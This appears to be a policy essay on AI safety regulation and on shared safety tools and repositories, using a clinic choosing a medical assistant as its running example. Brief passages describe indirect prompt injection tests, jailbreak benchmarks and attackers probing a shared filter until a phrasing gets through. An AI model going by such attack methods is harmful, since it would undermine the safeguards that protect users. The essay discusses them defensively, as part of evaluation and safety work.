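ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the code the default and most straightforward way for a developer to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties and, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains, must show how its other measures satisfy the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. They worried that the Act's threshold, a presumption covering any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, would soon include hundreds of models.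 The chapter applies to models, not to the systems other companies build with them, so it covers the clinic's supplier but not the clinic. It allows small companies simpler forms of compliance.

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow their own framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. The law makes previously voluntary commitments enforceable, but each company still writes its own and can revise them, as long as it publishes the change and the reason.

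Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House accord. It had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

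The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline with a signed contract and no audit. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force has also told laboratories to report incidents. A June executive order created a review of some models before release, but *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that companies can decline it and that the government has no power to block a launch. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

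*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares the three main proposals in Congress. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to stop a dangerous model, and would leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

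### Whether any of this changes what developers do

The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from the companies. In 2023 the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then designed a form on which organisations report how they follow the code. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes the first 19 reports, from February to April 2025. Participants said filling in the form helped them coordinate internally, compare themselves with others and clarify who was responsible for what.

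That benefit is real and takes little effort to get, but these organisations volunteered, and nobody checked what they did before or afterwards. All of them reported using several layers of safeguards, so that answer can't help a clinic choose between them. More usefully, the OECD found that companies selling to other businesses often share safety information privately with their clients, so a clinic should ask for it.

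Outside ratings are less flattering. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has experts grade the leading companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade among eight companies, a C+, and no company scored above a D on preparing for existential risks. The experts rely mainly on public documents and a survey of the companies, so a company can raise its grade by disclosing more without changing how it builds its systems.

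Disclosure can still be valuable. In another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The eleven-month gap is a good example. A company that has to write 186 pages about its risks every few months is more likely to look for such gaps.

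Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed people responsible for ethics at technology companies, who struggled to get attention in organisations that revolved around product launches. Their work was hard to express in the metrics that decided promotions, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. The product managers and researchers whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed described similar problems with hazard analysis. Neither study measured whether products became safer, but both suggest that a new policy will change little if the company still promotes people for launching on time.

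### Who should judge a developer

The obvious criticism of these arrangements is that companies mostly judge themselves. Anthropic defined its own threshold, measured its progress against it, decided when it had been met and is now deciding what happens next. Companies reply that outsiders lack the access and expertise to do better. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders lack information, but treat this as a reason for developers to report more. Under their proposal, governments would receive details of how companies train their models, while other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards. A developer would have to contribute reports to see anyone else's.

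METR's study shows that developers can choose to give outside evaluators access. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers. This exceeded METR's expectations, although METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. METR evidently had the expertise to use this access, since it noticed that "less than 2" meant 1.97. Governments can hire such experts too. The lead drafters of the EU code point to the UK AI Security Institute, which recruited from leading laboratories by hiring quickly and paying more than is usual for government work. They wanted the European AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

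Control of the evidence is the harder problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the risk METR was studying. But that is a reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, and Anthropic could still show it to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

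Outside reviews described as "independent" also vary in how much control the developer has over what is published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November study of acceleration, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release without payment, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

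A clinic network choosing a supplier will not see the redacted evidence, but it can ask who reviewed the model, who paid them, what they could access, and whether the supplier could change or block what they wrote.

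## Why developers would share safety tools, and why they might not

Every firm that builds a medical assistant, including the software firm that adapts the clinic's model, needs a test of how often an assistant gives harmful answers about medicines. Each can write its own, or they can pool their work in a repository, a shared and maintained collection of safety tools or practices.

### What fifty developers could save

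Suppose fifty developers each spend $200,000 on similar tests, $10 million in all. A shared version costs $1 million to build and $200,000 a year to maintain, and each firm spends $20,000 adapting it to its own product. In dollars, the first year costs

$$1{,}000{,}000 + 200{,}000 + 50 \times 20{,}000 = 2{,}200{,}000,$$

or $44,000 per firm.

No firm gains by building the shared version alone, because it would spend $1.22 million to avoid spending $200,000. Seven firms splitting the cost would each spend about $191,000, slightly less than they would on their own. But the other 43 could then use the result for $20,000, so every firm would rather let others build it. If they all wait, nobody builds it, which is the argument for public money or a joint fund. If all fifty contribute, each pays $24,000 towards the shared costs. If ten refuse, the rest each pay $30,000, still far less than the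 $200,000 they would otherwise spend.

A company could instead build the tests and sell them. At $50,000 per customer, it would need only 24 customers to cover the first year's shared costs. That might work well, but the company would have a commercial reason to keep its questions and scoring secret, so customers could not easily check them. It would also depend on income from the firms whose products it tests.

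The savings depend on the firms needing similar tests. If adapting the shared version cost each firm $176,000, sharing would save nothing in the first year. The $10 million estimate is also high, because a ten-person firm might never have spent $200,000 on testing. For that firm, pooling saves less money but provides a test it would otherwise have gone without, which probably matters more to patients.

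### Corrections, comparisons and gaps

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The US aviation regulator and NASA set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before publishing the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Flying has become far safer since then, but so many other things have changed that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

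AI developers could correct faults in a similar way. If fifty firms share a filter and one discovers that it misses a painkiller's brand name, the maintainers can fix it for all of them. If each firm had its own filter, the other 49 might not learn about the problem until a patient was injured.

Shared tests also make results comparable. A clinic can't compare two suppliers' failure rates if each supplier used its own test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study suggests that the scorer can affect the failure rate as much as the model does.

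A catalogue arranged by hazard would also show what is missing. The clinic's pharmacists might find twenty tests of medical knowledge but none that checks whether an assistant asks who will take a drug before stating a dose. A funder could then pay for that test instead of another test of medical knowledge.

Poorer countries could gain the most, because they have fewer specialists to write their own tests. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, an analysis from an Indian think tank, gives the example of Nigeria or Tanzania using shared benchmarks to check the fairness of an AI system the government is buying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes treating datasets, models and software interfaces as public infrastructure, on the model of India's digital payment system. It also suggests patent pools, in which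 owners license their patents together, as some drug companies have done for life-saving medicines.

However, the Oxford proposal warns that many of AI's harms in these countries are poorly documented. A catalogue can't show a gap for a hazard that nobody has recorded, so a repository built from rich countries' experience could look complete but miss what matters most elsewhere. The proposal recommends that these countries lead a review of how AI has helped and harmed people there.

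### Who pays after the launch

Funders tend to prefer paying for new tools to paying for maintenance. OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for a large part of the web, became the standard example of this problem in April 2014, when researchers revealed a flaw called Heartbleed. The flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys.

MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* reported that OpenSSL had 11 developers, who donated much of their time, and that its foundation employed one person full-time. Donations had come to $2,000 the year before. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for a codebase of more than half a million lines. The foundation also earned money from support contracts, but its representative Steve Marquess thought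 the work needed at least six people. According to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*, Marquess blamed large companies that sold products containing OpenSSL but paid nothing towards it.

After the damage was done, the Linux Foundation announced a three-year fund of at least $3.9 million for open-source projects, as IT World Canada reported. The fund paid for two full-time staff at OpenSSL and a security audit. The OpenSSL project was grateful but knew at the time that the funding could only be a short-term measure, and its own attempts to earn money by adding features for sponsors had not produced a reliable income (OpenSSL, 2023).

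David Chartier, whose company helped discover Heartbleed, rejected the idea that free riders were to blame for the bug. In WFIT's *Who Should Pay to Keep the Internet's Locks Secure* (2014), he argued that all software has bugs, whoever pays for it. That is true, but one full-time employee will find fewer bugs than six employees would.

A repository with a generous sponsor is also at risk, because the funding can end. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs it under a contract with the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that the existing list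 would have stayed online but MITRE would have stopped adding to it. Without new flaws, the list would soon have lost much of its use.

CISA extended the contract for 11 months. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, said that the problem had been contract administration, not a lack of funds, and that service was never interrupted. But a lapse would have affected the security teams who depended on the list in the same way whatever its cause. Members of the programme's board had long worried about relying on a single government, and they announced a separate foundation to take over the work.

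In January 2026 the board learned that the programme's funding would not run out that March. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write the agency's role into law. That could make the money steadier, but the programme would still depend on one government. A fund with many contributors is less vulnerable to losing one of them, but it also gives each an excuse to pay less.

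### Why money was not enough for PHP

Up to 70 per cent of websites may use the programming language PHP. The foundation that supports it has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server.

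The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes an audit for such flaws that the foundation organised in 2024 with money from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body. While fixing one of the problems from the audit, a developer noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws. If a request used up PHP's memory at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave incomplete data behind and later treat it as valid. At the time nobody knew how to exploit this.

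The security team developed several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash them, or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted over many months. In August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif reported on the same day that attackers could exploit the underlying fault. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed a lack of resources and the way the team made decisions. The team has begun to allow majority decisions.

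A shared safety test could have the same problem. If the maintainers find that a question about insulin has the wrong answer marked as correct, fixing it changes the scores of all fifty firms, and this year's results can't be compared with last year's. A firm whose score would fall has a reason to object, so someone needs the authority to make the correction anyway. The maintainers should also number each version so that nobody compares results from different versions by mistake.

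Maintenance is also becoming more work. The PHP project now receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, but the number of contributors has not doubled. Between 1 July and mid-October, its security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI makes such reports easier to write, though it also helps the team sort them. The $200,000 a year in the invented example could easily be too low. Even if it doubled, each firm's share would be only $8,000, so the difficulty is collecting the money every year. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation is still asking the companies that run on PHP to fund its security work.

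### When everyone has the same flaw

Suppose any test has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw that makes a dangerous assistant look safe. If fifty firms each write their own test and the flaws are independent, an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 firms will have a flawed test. If they all use the same test, the average is still 2.5, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all fifty firms have a flawed test at once.

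| | Fifty separate tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms with a flawed test | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that no firm has one | 8% | 95% |
| Chance that more than five firms have one | 4% | 5% |
| Chance that all fifty have one | Practically zero | 5% |

A flawed test shared by all fifty firms is worse than the equal averages suggest, because everyone's results agree and nobody has a reason to look for the flaw. If only three firms had it, comparison with the other 47 might reveal it, and a clinic could switch supplier. In October, government websites across Europe went offline at the same time while their operators hurried to fix PHP.

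However, pooling can make the flaw less likely. If the firms used part of the $7.8 million saving to check the shared test, and this cut the chance of a serious flaw to 1 per cent, the expected number of failures would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. Fifty separate tests are also less independent than assumed in the table, because firms tend to borrow from the same public benchmarks and use the same few language models as judges.

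The best reply is to build two shared tests, with different teams and methods, and have every firm run both. In the first year this would cost $2.4 million for the tests and $2 million for adaptation, less than half of the original $10 million. If the flaws were independent, the chance that both tests were flawed would be only 0.25 per cent, and the expected number of firms misled would be 0.125. The two teams might still overlook the same thing, so the real number would be higher, but it would have to be 20 times as high to equal the number expected with fifty separate tests.

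Users of a shared tool also share its fixes. When PHP was fixed, each website's operator had to install the update but did not have to write one. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that a wave of mass hacking had largely been averted. However, Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete earlier repair.

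### Whether openness helps attackers

Anyone can read PHP's code, and the two flaws had been in it for about a decade, but the rush to exploit them began when news leaked. Those working on the fix had kept it confidential since August. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. Several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). The web security company Cloudflare reported millions of attempts. Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's director, told Reuters that the foundation had no evidence of anyone succeeding before the disclosure or on a patched site.

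Developers can share a tool's code and still keep its unrepaired flaws private for a while. An AI safety repository would need a confidential way to report flaws, and a plan for releasing a fix early if a flaw becomes public. Outside researchers might also have found it harder to discover PHP's flaws if the code had been secret.

That reply works less well for filters and tests than for ordinary software. An attacker with a copy of a filter can privately try thousands of phrasings until one gets through, and a developer with a copy of a test can train a model on the answers. There also isn't always a patch, and a collection of working jailbreaks stays dangerous as long as models are vulnerable to them.

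So the maintainers have to decide separately whether to publish each piece. They could release the software that runs a test and some practice questions but keep the official questions private, as MLCommons does with AILuminate. They could give working attacks only to vetted testers. Outsiders can't check private material, so keeping it private should be the exception. For example, a test of whether an assistant asks who will take a medicine could be public, because it would help an attacker very little.

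### Misplaced trust and the wrong setting

People will read a tool's presence in a respected repository as a recommendation, even if the page warns them not to. A busy engineer who finds a medical filter in a government-backed catalogue may install it without asking how it was tested, and faulty tools do get listed. The maintainers can state at the top of each entry who checked the tool, on what data and when, or that nobody has checked it. This helps careful readers. Leaving out unchecked tools may be safer for everyone else, but a stricter repository will contain fewer tools.

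A good tool can also fail in a setting it was not made for. The painkiller that British patients call paracetamol is called acetaminophen in the United States, and each country has its own brand names. A filter built from American conversations could work very well in the United States but miss overdoses at a British clinic. Its test certificate would then give the clinic a false sense of security, which is arguably worse than knowing it has no filter.

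A shared tool should keep its general program separate from its local content. The program, which runs the conversations and counts failures, should work anywhere, but the drug names, languages and emergency numbers have to be local. The $20,000 for adaptation in the example pays for these local changes. A firm working in a language with few existing materials might need several times as much, so a public fund meant to reach poorer countries should pay for adapting tools as well as building them.

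### Secrets and competition law

A company may hold back a test because sharing it would reveal something about an unreleased model. For instance, an elaborate test of whether an agent can break into hospital networks suggests that the company has an agent worth testing. The company can share the test without its results, and can wait until the model is public. Some companies also sell safety as a feature and don't want to give their best filter to a rival. Withholding results or waiting doesn't remove that concern, so a repository will probably receive more tests than working safeguards.

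Companies also worry about competition law, which in the US and the EU restricts agreements between rivals. Fixing prices or jointly limiting what they sell clearly creates legal risk. Sharing a test for harmful medical answers is much less risky, particularly if outsiders can use it on the same terms. If five leading developers promised to hold back every model that failed the test, the risk would be higher, because their agreement could keep products off the market. Governments can reduce the risk by issuing guidance or by setting the requirement themselves.

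Aviation shows that rivals can pool sensitive information through an intermediary. Since 2007, US airlines have contributed flight data and safety reports to a programme that MITRE operates for the aviation regulator. MITRE combines the data and removes the airlines' identities, and the participants agree to use the results only for safety. But airlines had a strong shared interest in pooling this information, because a crash at one airline frightens passengers away from all of them. AI companies may not feel a similar interest until a serious accident hurts their whole industry.

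### Whether cheaper safety speeds up deployment

A firm that saves $156,000 on testing could spend it on launching sooner, and clinics that had put off buying an assistant might now buy one. Suppose ten clinics have assistants that each give one harmful answer a month. If shared tools halve that rate and twenty more clinics then install an assistant, the total rises from 10 harmful answers a month to 15, even though each assistant is safer.

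Whether patients are worse off depends on what those at the twenty new clinics did before. If they used public chatbots that gave two harmful answers a month per clinic, the total has fallen from 50 harmful answers a month to 15. If they phoned a pharmacist who almost never made a mistake, pooling has harmed patients.

This objection has no general answer, but it concerns the conditions for release more than sharing. A network that insists on fewer than one harmful answer a month won't accept a bad assistant because the test was cheap. Where no such limit exists, cheaper tools may well lead to more releases but not much more care. A funder could reduce this danger by asking firms that use the tools to publish their results, including failures.

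### Tools need people who can use them

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* criticises tool sharing more broadly, arguing that narrow technical tools do little without institutions around them. It compares AI with a new house, which the buyer trusts because building codes exist, the contractors have licences and the materials meet a standard.

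According to Partnership on AI, the equivalent arrangements for AI are incomplete. People who assess AI systems have no clear career path, code of conduct or accreditation. Too few customers demand an independent assessment, and developers have little incentive to give assessors access to their models and documents. Developing countries also face gaps in regulation, high costs, a shortage of specialists, and worries about diplomatic backlash. Partnership on AI wants governments to invest in the whole assessment system and to make assessment part of development instead of a final step.

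The clinic's own test supports this argument. Even if the software and the 473 conversations were free, two pharmacists would each have to grade every conversation. At ten minutes per conversation, that would take each of them about 79 hours. A network without pharmacists to spare could easily download the test but might never finish it. If it did finish, someone would still need the authority to delay the launch because of the result.

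But institutions also need tools to work with. A regulator that wants to train its first ten assessors can start much sooner with an existing test than if it had to write its own, and the assessors will soon discover which parts don't fit their country. According to CPPR, this is the main value of shared tools at present, because they make some oversight possible where there would otherwise be none. A fund with $2.2 million for a shared test would therefore do well to set some of it aside for teaching people to run the test, even if that means building a smaller one.

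## The repositories that exist and the Trusted AI Commons

The clinic network doesn't have to wait for fifty developers to set up a fund, because some shared collections of safety tools already exist. Its pharmacists could search one for a test of whether an assistant asks who will take a medicine before stating a dose, and for a filter that checks answers about medicines. The collection might be a catalogue, which describes tools and links to them, or a shared codebase, which contains the software itself. A catalogue can cover far more tools because its staff don't have to maintain them, but if a tool is faulty, they can only remove the entry and hope that the tool's developers fix it.

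### The OECD's catalogue

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* with partners that include NIST and the European Commission. Its definition of a tool covers almost anything that makes AI more trustworthy. Technical tools include software and benchmarks, procedural tools include guidelines and checklists, and educational tools include training courses. The catalogue also holds metrics, which are often formulas for properties such as fairness, and "use cases", in which people describe their experience with a tool.

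Anyone can submit a tool, whether or not they made it. A program also collects projects that many people have bookmarked or copied on GitHub, a website where developers share code. ChatGPT then fills in part of each tool's classification, such as its purpose and intended users, and people review the result.

On the same page, the OECD gives two thresholds for popularity, the top 1 per cent of projects and the top 10 per cent for each of its AI principles. Of 1,000 projects on transparency, either 10 or 100 would qualify. Neither threshold measures whether a tool works. A dose test written by three pharmacists might have no bookmarks, however good it was, so someone would have to submit it by hand.

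The catalogue is also confusing about vetting. The OECD says its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but according to a disclaimer at the bottom of the page, neither the OECD nor its member countries have vetted or endorsed the tools. Staff probably check the descriptions, while nobody checks the tools. If so, the clinic could assume that a listed filter exists and works roughly as described, but it would have to find out for itself how many wrong doses the filter catches.

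Twice a year the OECD encourages organisations to update their entries, and it removes any entry that goes two years without an update. A filter whose makers last updated its entry in January 2025 could therefore still be in the catalogue in December 2026, when the models it was built to check would be long out of date. The OECD's account of its own methods is also out of date. It still lists Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to software, as a source of new metrics, but Meta closed that site in July 2025.

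#### What the catalogue added in November 2026

Between 4 and 12 November 2026, the OECD added 14 entries, of which ten were technical (one also counted as educational) and four were procedural. They vary a great deal in how useful they would be to a clinic:

- **Indirect Prompt Injection Lab** tests a mock support agent that retrieves documents containing hidden instructions. It runs five attacks on three models, first with no defence and then with each of four defences. A script reads the tool logs to separate attempts from successful harm.
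- **EduFair-Bench** checks whether an AI tutor teaches a simulated student less well when the student's gender, first language or family background changes.
- **TrustedMCP** grades the connectors that link agents to outside tools from A to D, using four public checks that include known vulnerabilities and maintenance.
- **The GCC AI and Data Protection checklist** gives companies in Qatar 13 points to check when they use AI with personal data, each with the legal article behind it.
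- **Bernstein** runs several AI agents in parallel and tests each one's output before merging it with the rest.

The clinic could use the first of these almost as it stands, because its assistant reads hospital letters that might contain hidden instructions. It could also borrow the design of EduFair-Bench to test whether patients who write in a second language get worse answers. An A from TrustedMCP would be less informative, because a well-maintained connector with no known vulnerabilities can still fetch the wrong patient's record if the clinic has set the permissions badly. Bernstein seems to be mainly a way to get more work out of agents, which shows how broad the OECD's definition of a tool is.

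The pharmacists would have found a useful security test, but none of the 14 evaluates whether an assistant asks who will take a medicine, which is what they wanted to test.

The number of entries is a poor guide to how much the catalogue offers. In October, CREST, a cybersecurity association, had one entry for its nine principles on AI and another for a charter whose signatories support the same nine principles. Upload dates can also make a tool look newer than it is. TrustLLM, a set of tests for language models, appeared in the catalogue in October 2026, but its developers had presented it at a conference in 2024.

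Some entries are current and important, though. In October the catalogue added version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which followed a draft that MLCommons had considered unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. The benchmark applies known jailbreak methods to prompts in 11 hazard categories and compares the results with the system's safety when it is not under attack. The catalogue lists it between a general toolkit and an early-stage record-keeping product for Korean law, and doesn't show which of the three has had the most scrutiny. The entries also contain no figures on how many people use each tool.

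### A catalogue that starts from the risk

Developers who know what kind of tool they need can search by type, but many start with a hazard and don't know what would reduce it. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that joined its work to the OECD's in 2024, tried to help them. Its SAFE project, later named GRASP, linked risks to possible solutions. The clinic's team could in principle look up "wrong medical advice" and find the measures researchers had proposed against it.

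The project's report of March 2025 describes about 80 articles but doesn't systematically rate how effective the solutions are. This is a serious gap, because some measures against a hazard can be far more effective than others. A second filter, a monthly audit and a compulsory question about who will take the medicine would all be reasonable entries under "wrong medical advice". The question would probably prevent more harm at the clinic than the other two, but without ratings the clinic would have no reason to try it first.

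According to the report, updates also depend on funding. A list last updated in March 2025 would lack the results O'Brien and colleagues published later that year on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, as well as later findings on how to filter models' answers with less computing power. It would still help developers find older ideas, but they would have to search elsewhere for recent ones.

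The published report had a placeholder where the platform's web address should have been. This was a small slip, but the report was meant to introduce the platform, and readers who wanted to use it couldn't get there from the report.

### Software that developers can run

ROOST, Inspect and AI Verify offer code instead of descriptions. Developers can download the software, run it, and propose corrections that the maintainers can include in the next version.

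#### ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its backers include Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, and by the launch it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. ROOST comes from the online safety tradition. One of its tools, Osprey, began as Discord's internal system for spotting and acting on suspicious behaviour. Discord had relied on Osprey at scale before sharing it, which is better evidence that the tool works than how many people have bookmarked it.

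ROOST also helped OpenAI with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying content, released in October 2025. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reads it each time it judges a piece of text. The clinic's pharmacists could write that an answer may not state a dose until the patient has said who will take the medicine, and change the rule the next day without retraining the model. But a model that reasons about a policy needs more time and computing power than a small filter trained for one task. OpenAI also acknowledged that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

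This is probably the closest match to the filter the pharmacists wanted, but they would still have to test it on their own assistant's wrong answers.

#### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations, in May 2024. The developer supplies a dataset of inputs, a procedure for getting the system to respond, and a scorer that grades each response. Inspect runs them together and logs every exchange. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 100 ready-made evaluations, many from outside contributors whose code the maintainers review. METR switched to Inspect for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, so experienced evaluators evidently trust it.

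For the clinic, the dataset could be the opening messages of its 473 test conversations. In the procedure, a second language model would play the patient for the rest of each conversation, using facts from last year's records. For the scorer, a language model could sort the answers before two pharmacists make the final decision. The clinic's engineers would also have to connect Inspect to the patients' web page. They wouldn't have to build the software that runs the tests, but writing the questions and grading the answers would still be most of the work.

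In September 2026 the institute worked with EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study how people evaluate AI, on making results reproducible. Two teams can run the same questions and get different results because one used a newer version of the model, another judge or slightly different instructions. They can also differ by chance. If an assistant gives a harmful answer in 0.5 per cent of hazardous conversations, it has a 32 per cent chance of passing the clinic's test, which allows one failure in 473. Two independent runs would therefore reach opposite verdicts with a probability of

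$$2 \times 0.32 \times 0.68 \approx 0.43.$$

If the supplier says its assistant passed and the clinic finds that it failed, both tests may be sound. But the supplier and the clinic can rule out other explanations only if both have recorded exactly what they ran. A shared framework makes this much easier because both teams' logs have the same format.

#### AI Verify

Singapore's government launched AI Verify as a pilot in 2022. In 2023, it made the software public and set up a foundation to look after it. The original toolkit combines technical tests of properties such as fairness and robustness with process checks, in which a company documents how it manages risks under 11 principles, but the toolkit sets no pass mark. The foundation later added Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks and red-teaming on applications built with language models.

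Singapore also ran a pilot in 2025 to find out how testing works in practice. The foundation paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. This kind of help may be more useful to a clinic than another tool to download, because a tester who has already examined a similar assistant knows which questions to ask. It is also harder to share than software, because each pairing takes up specialists' time.

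### From an AI Safety Commons to a Trusted AI Commons

India has proposed the most ambitious collection, the Trusted AI Commons, originally called the "AI Safety Commons". CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) is the programme for a meeting on 11 December 2025 at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), where CeRAI is a research centre. The repository might contain datasets, benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance protocols, with a focus on the Global South (roughly, developing countries). The founder of MLCommons was due to give the opening talk on the idea, and about 20 people were to discuss it in a closed session. IIT Madras (2025) described the commons as an open and collaborative "ecosystem of resources".

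Before the summit India was to host in February 2026, Abhishek Singh, head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, spoke of a related plan for a "Trust Commons" that would deal with bias, deepfakes and the watermarking of AI-generated content. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*, India also intended to propose a common funding facility to support this and a separate collection of AI applications.

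By the summit, the word "safety" had been dropped from the name. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the same change across the summit, where the organising idea shifted from safety to the spread of AI and its benefits for development. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the working group that produced the Commons, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He defends the broader framing in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), an interview with Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India. Ravindran argues that countries hoping to use AI for basic healthcare and education should not have to focus first on a very small risk of human extinction. He also considers trust a broader idea than safety, because people need to be able to see that a system is safe.

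The argument is reasonable for a clinic, whose dose test would belong under either name, but it is weaker for models' most dangerous abilities. A country that lets people run open-weight models has to consider misuse as well as healthcare, and Ravindran himself said in June that recent models' ability to find and exploit software flaws had surprised people.

#### A federated repository

According to CPPR, the framework behind the Commons starts from the observation that countries broadly agree on principles for responsible AI but often lack the tools, technical help and institutions to put them into practice. Its remedy is an open collection of evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. Any country can adapt these tools and use them under its own laws.

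The repository is meant to be federated, which normally means that each organisation hosts its own tools and a shared index makes them easy to find. Ravindran describes the plan as one central repository. These descriptions are consistent if only the index is central. In that case, a hospital in Nairobi could find a British dose test through the Commons, but the British team would still have to maintain it. If that team ran out of money, the test would become unavailable unless someone else had kept a copy.

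The Commons is to have a small secretariat hosted by India, an informal steering group that meets twice a year, and volunteers who contribute the resources. This arrangement is cheap and lets countries take part without giving up any authority, but it leaves most of the daily work to the secretariat. The steering group can choose priorities, such as tests in African languages, but the secretariat has to act on urgent problems between meetings, such as a listed test that marks a dangerous dose as correct.

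#### The declaration, the framework and the guidance note

The summit produced several documents on overlapping subjects, and readers can easily confuse who supports which. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists the framework for the Commons, a guidance note on AI governance, and the summit's main declaration as separate documents.

| Document | What it does | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Recognises the development of the Commons, among many other things | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development |
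| Framework for the Trusted AI Commons | Sets up the repository and the groups that run it | 22 countries and UNICEF, according to CPPR |
| Guidance note on AI governance | Lists issues that a national AI policy should address | 22 countries, according to Singh and Ravindran |

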